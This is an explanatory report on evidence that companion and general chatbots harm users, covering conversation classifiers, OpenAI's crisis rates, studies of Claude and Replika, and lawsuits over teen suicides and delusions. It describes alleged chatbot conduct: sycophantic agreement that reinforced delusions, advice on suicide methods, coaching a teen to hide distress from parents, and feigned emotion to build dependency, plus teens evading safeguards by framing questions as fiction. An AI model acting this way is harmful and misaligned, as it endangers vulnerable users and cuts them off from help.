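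Asking teenagers to stop using a chatbot would test the effect of the whole product, but not the critics' claim that human-likeness causes the harm. To test that claim, a company could randomly choose some teenagers' accounts, with consent, and stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings or promising to always be there, while leaving the other accounts unchanged. No child would get a more human-like chatbot than before. Companies already run this kind of experiment on their products, so the main addition would be a questionnaire, because the company would need to measure the teenagers' well-being as well as their engagement.

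## Usage records, and what happens when a companion is changed or withdrawn

Companies store what hundreds of millions of people write to chatbots. These records cover very heavy users and rare crises, which trials mostly miss. Since nobody can read all the conversations, companies use software to sort them, and small sorting errors can badly distort the results.

### How companies search conversations

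At first, OpenAI's investigators searched for problems like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of distress or self-harm, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. More recently, OpenAI has used language models to review millions of conversations for misbehaviour by ChatGPT and judge how it affected the user.

People read only a small part of chatbot conversations. If OpenAI detects that a user is planning to harm someone else, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

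Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, explain in detail how such a search works. The study, by OpenAI with the MIT Media Lab, used 25 classifiers. For each one, a language model answers a written question about a conversation with yes, no or unsure. Five of the questions are broad, such as whether the conversation suggests loneliness or dependence. If the answer to any of these is yes, the model also answers narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey". The researchers kept only the answers, and no person read the conversations.

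A long conversation gives a classifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. It will wrongly flag 0.5% of five-message conversations but 18% of 200-message conversations, so people who write a lot will seem more emotional even if they aren't. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in a separate analysis. For ChatGPT's ordinary users, they had the classifier label each conversation as a whole, which should reduce the problem.

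### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues studied people who talked to ChatGPT in its Advanced Voice Mode, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They defined heavy users as anyone among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on any one day, and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. In total, the software classified over three million conversations.

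Even among heavy users, emotional use was concentrated in a few people. The researchers examined about 6,000 heavy users who wrote mostly in English. For most classifiers, most of these users had fewer than 1% of their conversations flagged, or none. Only the top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. That tenth comes from an already extreme group, so the share among all ChatGPT users must be much smaller.

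Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users for up to three months. Signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group. The team could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused the increase.

In a survey of 4,076 heavy and ordinary voice users, only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did also triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that they were detecting something real. However, people chose whether to answer, and the comparison between answers and conversations covered only about 400 respondents.

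Usage records can be misleading about causes, such as whether a human-sounding voice draws out emotion. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers responded three to ten times as often to voice as to text. But in the trial that randomly assigned people to voice or text, the chatbot's text replies triggered the classifiers more often than its spoken ones. The gap in the usage records is probably due in large part to who chooses to speak to ChatGPT and what they want to talk about.

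The same trial linked heavier use to greater loneliness and dependence. Safety researchers at OpenAI suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the trial was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI did not adopt the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

Children's use is also concentrated in a small group. A study reported in Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) used a parental monitoring app to record how long children spent on generative AI. Those who used it averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. The average is 13 times the median, which means that a few children account for most of the time.

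### OpenAI's weekly crisis rates

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave the first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used that figure to calculate that 1.2 million people had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

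OpenAI has since told reporters that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If the rate of 0.15% still held, 1.8 million of 1.2 billion users would now show signs of suicidal planning.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users and the same rate |
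|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |

The rate may well have changed, since OpenAI has changed both its models and its detection methods. It does not appear to have published newer rates. A later OpenAI post reports safer replies in suicide and self-harm cases, but not how many such cases there are. One person can also show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The number of users is uncertain too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that the company's method can count someone more than once if they have several accounts or devices.

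The larger uncertainty comes from the classifier. Its estimate depends on the share of real cases it catches, s, and the share of other users it wrongly flags, f. If the true rate is p, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Rearranging gives

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

As with the alerts to parents, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the event is rare, so f matters enormously. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but has not published either error rate for these estimates. The following invented error rates would all produce a measured rate of 0.15%:

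| Real cases the classifier catches | Other users it wrongly flags | True rate | People, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Half | None | 0.30% | 3.6 million |
| 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | 750,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 667 | 0% | None |

The last row shows that a classifier could be right about 99.85% of people who are not in crisis and still produce OpenAI's entire figure from false alarms, although some ChatGPT users are certainly suicidal. OpenAI's figure could also be too low, because many suicidal people never tell a chatbot. Both 750,000 and 3.6 million are compatible with what OpenAI has published.

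### Distress among users and harm from the product

Even a perfect count would measure only how many users are in distress, and most of them might have been just as distressed without ChatGPT. In the United States, about one adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, according to the government's national survey on drug use and health. Any product with a billion users, including a search engine or a weather app, will have many who are suicidal. They are easier to see in ChatGPT because people tell it how they feel.

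To estimate harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot, or with a different version of it. OpenAI could compare crisis rates among similar users who received a new model in different weeks. It could also check whether people who mention suicide are more or less likely to mention it again after a good reply. The published rates come from neither kind of analysis, and they don't measure how often conversations helped people.

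The figure for emotional attachment is closer to measuring an effect of the product, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI tries to separate ordinary enthusiasm from attachment that harms relationships, duties or well-being. But a person with no one else to talk to might show the same signs as someone who has abandoned their friends for the chatbot, and a reader often cannot tell from a transcript whether the isolation or the attachment came first.

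### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic's 2025 study *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* also found that only a small share of conversations with a general-purpose assistant are emotional. Its software classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional, including those about coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive during these conversations, but that is weak evidence of how they felt the next day.

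The study also found that Claude resisted what users wanted in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. Anthropic saw this partly as a benefit, because people could discuss difficult subjects without being judged. This lack of resistance could equally be a weakness if a user needed to hear that they were wrong.

Sharma and colleagues searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that could weaken a user's own judgement. An assistant might distort a user's beliefs by confirming an unfounded theory, or their value judgements by declaring a partner manipulative after hearing one side of a quarrel. It might distort their actions by writing a message to that partner, which the user sends unchanged. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about one in 6,000.

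These rates are shares of conversations, whereas OpenAI's are shares of users in a given week, so they are not comparable. If the risk were the same in every conversation, about 1.5% of people who have 20 conversations a week would encounter the first problem each week. But the risk is much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in those about programming, so fewer people encounter the problem, but they encounter it more often.

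Sharma and colleagues measured potential harm, but they also found some conversations in which people had apparently acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. The share of conversations with potential for harm grew over the period their data covered. They could not tell whether this was because the model had changed or because people had begun to bring it more personal problems.

Both studies concern an assistant for adults, whose maker has a reputation for caution. They say little about teenagers on a companion app.

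### Donated companion conversations

Companion companies have published much less about their users' conversations, so outside researchers ask users to donate them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions: How Human-Chatbot Relationships Influence Well-Being*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated chats. People with fewer social ties were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship. Using it this way was associated with lower well-being, especially among people who used it intensively and disclosed a lot to it. Like the surveys of teenagers, the study does not show whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first.

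Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance and harm in chats that Replika and Character.AI users had donated to an earlier project. Of that project's 303 survey participants, 167 agreed to share their chats, and 130 supplied usable transcripts. The researchers left out transcripts that were only storytelling, because a user who writes a character's lines is not describing their own feelings. That left 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five people read each transcript and marked any of 14 behaviours associated with overreliance.

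At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The most common behaviour by far was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which is the advertised use of a companion app. This included asking about the chatbot's past "life as a spy". Only five transcripts included a statement that the user did not need to talk to other people, and only one showed a user returning compulsively to the chatbot.

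The strongest signs came from a small number of users, as they did with ChatGPT. Five transcripts contained 61% of the user messages marked for overreliance. This is partly because a few people donated very long histories, while half donated fewer than about 50 messages, including the chatbot's.

The researchers found harm in 12 transcripts, usually negative feelings that arose in the conversation itself. One man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it responded by asking his name. Another user felt guilty for not spending enough time with a companion. Nguyen and colleagues also counted dependence on the chatbot as a kind of harm, and emotional dependence was one of their 14 signs of overreliance, so some of the overlap they found between overreliance and harm comes from their definitions.

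The transcripts are also poor evidence of how a relationship develops, because many cover only a short period. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, half had chat histories spanning less than about two and a half hours, though a few spanned many months.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether software could find the same behaviours, and it did so satisfactorily for 12 of the 14. But the test included one real example for every four messages without the behaviour, and real examples are far rarer in the full collection. Claims that the companion is the user's only source of support, for instance, appeared in 16 of 12,726 user messages. A detector that found 90% of the real examples in the test, and was right 90% of the time when it flagged a message, would wrongly flag 2.5% of the messages without the behaviour. At the same rates, it would correctly flag about 14 messages in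 the full collection and wrongly flag about 318, so only 4% of its flags would be right.

This example is somewhat pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately made half of the test's other messages hard to tell apart from real ones. Nguyen and colleagues say the detectors' accuracy in normal use is untested, and they advise against drastic intervention based on an automated alarm. Interrupting a conversation that someone finds supportive could itself do harm.

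### When a company changes a companion

People who choose to stop using a companion may do so because they feel better or because they feel worse. When a company changes the product for everyone overnight, the timing doesn't depend on any one user's mood. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because it separates cause from effect somewhat as random assignment would.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to minors. Replika then removed erotic role-play, which it had been selling to paying customers, and companions that had acted as affectionate partners began to turn their users away. Many users described the change as if someone they loved had died or had a brain injury, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In March the company restored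 the feature for people who had joined before February.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, studied users' reaction to the update through forum posts, surveys and experiments. Users who felt that their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. Replika users also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Their grief must therefore have been more than annoyance at losing a feature they had paid for, though that annoyance surely explains some of the anger.

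The shutdown of another companion app, Soulmate, had similar effects. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Jaime Banks in which Soulmate users described the shutdown as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o showed that people can form such attachments to a general-purpose assistant. Protests in August 2025 led OpenAI to bring the model back for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be at most 900,000 people, since ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users that month and fewer daily ones. Only paying customers could choose the old model, so the share of them who used it was considerably higher than 0.1%.

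*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, while others had lost what they regarded as a companion. Many were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Counting protesters would therefore overstate how many were emotionally attached, but the posts also leave out anyone who grieved in private.

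There were earlier hints that some people would react badly. In the survey Phang and colleagues conducted nine months before GPT-5's release, heavy voice users reported slightly more distress than others at changes in the model's voice or personality.

### What grief shows about attachment

Both Replika and ChatGPT kept working after the changes, and GPT-5 was more capable in most respects. Users who mourned had lost a particular character and a familiar way of being spoken to. Their grief is strong evidence that some attachments are real and specific to one companion, while a questionnaire about a month of short conversations provides only weaker evidence.

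Grief over losing a companion is much better evidence that users were attached to it than that the attachment was bad for them. People also grieve for dogs that made their lives better. Distress when a chatbot is unavailable is part of the definition of emotional dependence, but a permanent loss would upset many people who could easily have managed a weekend without the app. Someone might have been healthier while using the companion than before, and then become worse off than ever when they lost it.

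The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks and became less lonely does not necessarily contradict these accounts, because its participants had volunteered, knew they could return, and mostly used AI for work. Its result can't be applied directly to a person who loses an AI partner of two years through an update.

The reactions show that a sudden change can harm people who are already attached to a companion, whatever effect it had on them before. This gives companies a reason to change such products gradually. It also complicates the critics' demand for less human-like chatbots, because removing warmth may hurt current users while protecting future ones.

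OpenAI could use its existing records to compare signs of crisis in people who used GPT-4o until its last day with those in similar people who had switched earlier. The comparison should cover several months before and after the model was removed. If the first group's distress rose and then fell below its old level, their attachment to the model had probably been harming them. If their distress rose and stayed high, losing the model may have deprived them of real support.

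### Users who credit Replika with preventing suicide

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that a companion can save lives. The researchers surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for at least a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts or kept them from attempting suicide. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so more might have said so if asked. More students said Replika had encouraged their relationships with people than said it had replaced those relationships.

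Nguyen and colleagues quote a similar statement from one of the donated conversations, in which a woman who treated her Replika or Character.AI companion as a romantic partner told it, "You saved me and helped keep me alive". She also felt guilty about neglecting the companion and was hurt when it seemed less interested in her, so help and dependence can evidently occur in the same relationship.

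These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they cannot show how many lives Replika saved. Suicidal thoughts often pass, so some of the 30 students might have recovered anyway or found help elsewhere. The survey had no comparison group. It included only people who had kept using the app for a month, so it missed those who felt worse and quit sooner, and it could not include anyone who had died. The answers also date from before ChatGPT, when Replika combined a much weaker language model with scripted replies, so they may not apply to current companions.

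Researchers also can't weigh a figure of 3% against the number of known deaths to calculate whether companions do more good than harm. Users report the benefits themselves, often years before anyone could check them, while the deaths come to light through families and courts. To compare the two, researchers would have to follow people at risk of suicide, some who use companions and some who don't, and count suicide attempts in both groups.

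## Deaths, other serious incidents and lawsuits

Most of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from families' lawsuits. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's account of events before the company has responded. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a user's death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the allegation that a chatbot used sexually suggestive language and asked the boy if "he had a plan" for suicide. Garcia's lawyers blamed the lack of effective age checks and characters that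 presented themselves as real people.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. In a brief quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the suit to earlier ones over music, films and video games that courts had dismissed. It argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the public's right to receive such speech, that its app is a service and not a product, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company owed.

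In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so she did not rule on what the chatbot did to Setzer.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others brought by the families of teenagers, on confidential terms, so there will be no such finding. Companies settle both strong and weak cases to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement is weak evidence of who was right.

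### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help him write a suicide note (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a 2026 article in a University of Minnesota law journal). They also allege that it discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts (case summary, *Raine v. OpenAI*).

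The Raines blame OpenAI partly for letting Adam's conversations continue even though, by their count, its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They also say that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to cut off conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Several months of chats can contain both a hundred referrals and many harmful replies, so both sides' counts could be correct. The argument about breached terms seems weaker. OpenAI could have expected a real teenager to get around the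 safeguards, because researchers posing as teenagers got past the same kind of safeguard by saying a question was for a story.

The case has moved slowly and does not appear to have a trial date. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated it with 11 others, so one judge manages the preparations for trial, though each case still rests on its own facts. OpenAI supported this and Adam's father opposed it. The order also put all 12 cases on hold until a judge was assigned. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the assigned judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs.

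The lawyers who asked for coordination blame the same features in all their cases: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability that can take the place of other people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in their motion concern deaths. Raine and a 17-year-old were the only minors, and the others who died were between 23 and 48.

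Not every suit fits this account of dependency. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, sued in October over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no known history of mental illness. His father says "a few conversations" over three months convinced Mathias that he could not live a good life. If that is right, the danger was in the ideas ChatGPT discussed with him rather than in heavy use or attachment, so limits on session length would probably not have helped.

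### The suit over Gemini and a 13-year-old

In November 2026 a North Carolina family sued Google over their daughter, who is alive and is called Emma in the court papers. Her school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app on its laptops but not Google's search engine, which includes AI Mode, a chatbot that runs on Gemini, according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026).

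Emma's parents allege that she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. They say that Gemini convinced her that she had several serious psychological disorders, gave her information about ending her life, coached her on hiding her distress and helped her plan her funeral. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) quotes her asking it, "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions".

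On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". The counsellor who received the alert had left the school nine months earlier, but warned Emma's parents. Her mother, who was away, logged into Emma's account and watched her write a suicide note until her father reached her. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) quotes the family's claim that Google's own products never issued an alert.

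The family's lawyers blame Google for putting the chatbot into search results, where Emma found it without looking for it, and for withholding pupils' chat records from schools and parents. They also allege that executives knew the new model was dangerous and rushed it out to catch up with competitors. Google says that it is reviewing the claims and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. The case is a month old, and no court has ruled on it.

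Emma's question about her "addiction" suggests that she had become dependent on a tool that Google did not market as a companion. Her lawyers' summary describes compulsive use and dangerous answers, but does not mention the chatbot professing affection for her. One of the family's claims relies on California's law on companion chatbots, so the court may have to decide whether a search feature can count as a companion chatbot.

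Emma's distress began in the month she started using AI Mode heavily, which fits her parents' account. The timing would also fit if she had become depressed that winter for other reasons and asked a chatbot about it as a result. Even then, Gemini could have made the depression worse.

### Delusions after long chats

Other suits concern delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them. Psychiatrists have published few detailed cases involving chatbots. In 2025 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and told her she was not crazy.

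She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions cleared up in hospital but returned three months later, after she stopped her antipsychotic medication, resumed the stimulants and continued to use chatbots intensively. The logs show how the chatbot reinforced her delusion, but it is impossible to tell from this case whether she would have become psychotic without it.

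Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the same university, reported treating 12 people with psychosis-like symptoms after extended chatbot use. Most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. Because he saw only people who had fallen ill, the number of patients does not indicate how risky extended use is.

A case report in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting down on table salt, replaced it with sodium bromide for three months, and developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. The harm did not depend on an emotional bond with the chatbot.

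Newspapers often call these cases "AI psychosis", but the term is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis can involve hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions, and some psychiatrists object that the reported cases mostly involve delusions alone. The term also implies that AI was the cause, which is disputed. Doctors would normally give these patients an existing diagnosis, such as delusional disorder or bipolar disorder. Delusions have long featured the technology of their time, including radio and television, so a delusion about a chatbot does not show that a chatbot caused it.

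Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot answers. If someone suggests to a sycophantic chatbot that they have made a great discovery, it agrees and elaborates on the idea, and they can then build on its reply. Allan Brooks, a plaintiff in one of the coordinated cases, spent three weeks in 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of the messages for unwavering agreement with him.

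Delusions can also endanger other people. Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines, has sued OpenAI on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The firm alleges that ChatGPT validated the son's belief that she was a threat to him. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI asked a federal judge to halt a related suit because it was so similar to the state case, but the judge refused. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether the allegations are true.

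### The states' suits against OpenAI

Ten American states sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida was first, and its attorney general also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

| State | Date | Main legal claims | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deceptive and unfair practices, public nuisance | Orders to end the practices and the nuisance, money from OpenAI and Altman |
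| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, separately | 14 October | Breach of consumer protection laws, public nuisance | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages, limits on self-improving AI |
| Texas | 23 October | Deceptive practices, breach of a state law on children's online safety | A ban on use by minors, $10,000 per violation, independent safety reviews |

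The states mainly argue that OpenAI deceived parents. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites posts that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states that sued in October point to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and to safeguards that are easy to get around.

The states also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to win trust and build dependency. Florida describes ChatGPT as "a tool that feigns human compassion" to collect children's data, and alleges that its memory feature, which was on by default, simulated a personal bond. Texas alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions to gain users' trust and increase their engagement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing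 personal information with parents or friends.

To win on deception, the states must prove that OpenAI made statements likely to mislead consumers. They do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. Winning on deception would therefore establish less about harm than a family's win would. The states' public nuisance claim, however, requires evidence that ChatGPT endangers the public.

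The argument about dependency rests more on what OpenAI intended. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o after users in its A/B test liked it, but its published account describes a misjudgement. To prove that OpenAI deliberately tried to make people dependent, the states would probably need internal documents stating that aim.

In response to the October suits, OpenAI said it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants rules for the whole industry. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states respond that the current version is not clearly safer. Researchers who tested it found that some of the new protections failed.

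These ten suits are not ten independent investigations. The eight October complaints overlap, and the Texas petition repeats Florida's accusation of "a web of deceit". Florida says in its complaint that it knows OpenAI's public statements first-hand but makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for things a party believes but has not witnessed. Politics may also play a part. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, points out that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate.

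### Is a chatbot a product?

American law makes it easier to sue over products than over services, so it matters whether a chatbot is a product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

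In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas the app expressed. A claim about a missing age check clearly belongs to the first group, and a claim about a chatbot's argument that life is pointless belongs to the second.

A chatbot's human-like manner is harder to classify as a product feature or as speech, because it consists of words. Kirk and colleagues' trial may help plaintiffs. The researchers raised and lowered a chatbot's warmth by changing a single number, which makes warmth look more like a product setting than an opinion.

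Plaintiffs must then show that the design was defective. In California a design can be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and courts consider whether a safer alternative was practicable. The same trial suggests that a colder chatbot could be such an alternative, since adults found the warm and cold versions equally helpful. A company could answer that Kim and colleagues' data suggest a colder chatbot would be somewhat less helpful to children, and that warmth comforts lonely people.

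### Is its output protected speech?

The First Amendment usually prevents courts from making a publisher pay because a book or film influenced someone. If it protects a chatbot's replies in the same way, many of these suits will fail.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway left open whether the chatbot's output is protected speech, saying she was "not prepared" to treat it as speech at that stage. Accounts of the case often overstate this ruling. Tech Justice Law, for example, says that the outputs are not protected speech because no human intended to express anything. Conway also accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, as The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes. Her decision does not bind other courts, because it was a trial judge's early ruling in a case that later settled.

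The companies' better argument is based on users' rights. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a pessimistic philosopher has an interest in an honest answer, whether or not the chatbot has intentions. The argument is weaker when a chatbot helps someone carry out a specific plan to hurt themselves, because laws against assisting suicide apply to people who do it with words. Four of the coordinated cases rely on California's law against assisting suicide.

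In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. The protection covers only information from someone else, and a company whose model writes a chatbot's replies seems to have created that information itself.

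User-made characters are a harder case because the user writes the character's description and the company's model generates what the character says. The company could argue that the user is responsible for a cruel character, but a company that helps create content can lose the protection.

Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have already rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. That seems premature, because lawyers writing in The National Law Review in May still treated it as a possible defence. Rulings on social media are clearer. According to Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, a California judge in November 2025 again refused to let Section 230 block claims that platforms' designs had harmed young users, and sent three cases to trial. If Section 230 does not protect the design of platforms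 that host users' posts, it is unlikely to protect the design of chatbots, because the company's own model writes the replies.

### How would a family prove the cause?

Causation may be the hardest question. A family must usually show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed substantially to the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anything a defendant did earlier, but they make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. Companies also argue that they could not have foreseen what happened. In the Florida State case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

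Statistics alone might not satisfy a court even if a chatbot really does cause deaths. Among users who die, the share whose deaths are due to the chatbot is roughly

(risk with the chatbot − risk without it) / risk with the chatbot

Suppose that 2 in 100,000 teenagers of a certain kind would die by suicide in a year without a companion chatbot, and 3 in 100,000 with one. The chatbot would then cause one in three suicides among its users. Yet each family could show only a 33% chance that the chatbot caused their own child's death, and a court normally requires more than 50%. The statistics alone would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

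Nobody has measured these risks for chatbots, so families have to rely on the details of each case. It would help them to show that the person changed suddenly after a particular conversation, or that the final plan closely followed the chatbot's suggestions. The company will look for other causes, such as bullying, earlier suicide attempts or trouble at home. Lawyers in the social media trials have already argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence is painful for families, but without it a jury might blame an app for harm a parent caused.

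### What these cases can show

A full transcript can show what no trial could ethically test, such as what happens when a suicidal teenager talks to a chatbot that might agree with him. It records who first raised suicide, what the chatbot said when the user considered telling a parent, and whether its warnings became rarer over the months. If the chatbot told a boy to hide his plans from his mother and he then did so, that is good evidence of how a chatbot can cut someone off from help. One well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen.

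The public rarely sees the full transcript. Plaintiffs' lawyers quote the chatbot's worst replies, while the company cites its referrals to a helpline. Even a full transcript doesn't show what the user told friends or what they were thinking when the chat ended.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to how often chatbots contribute to deaths. Worldwide, about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, more than 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have discussed suicide with it. Stan reports that just over 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. Many families never find the chats, and few of those who do will sue, so the number of deaths to which chatbots contributed could be much larger than the number of suits. It could also be smaller, if most of the users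 who died would have died anyway.

The plaintiffs are also an unusual group. Lawyers prefer cases with a shocking transcript and no obvious alternative explanation for the harm, because these are easier to win. This may be why so many complaints describe a happy child with no history of mental illness. Users with a long history of depression may be at greater risk, but they rarely appear in these lawsuits.

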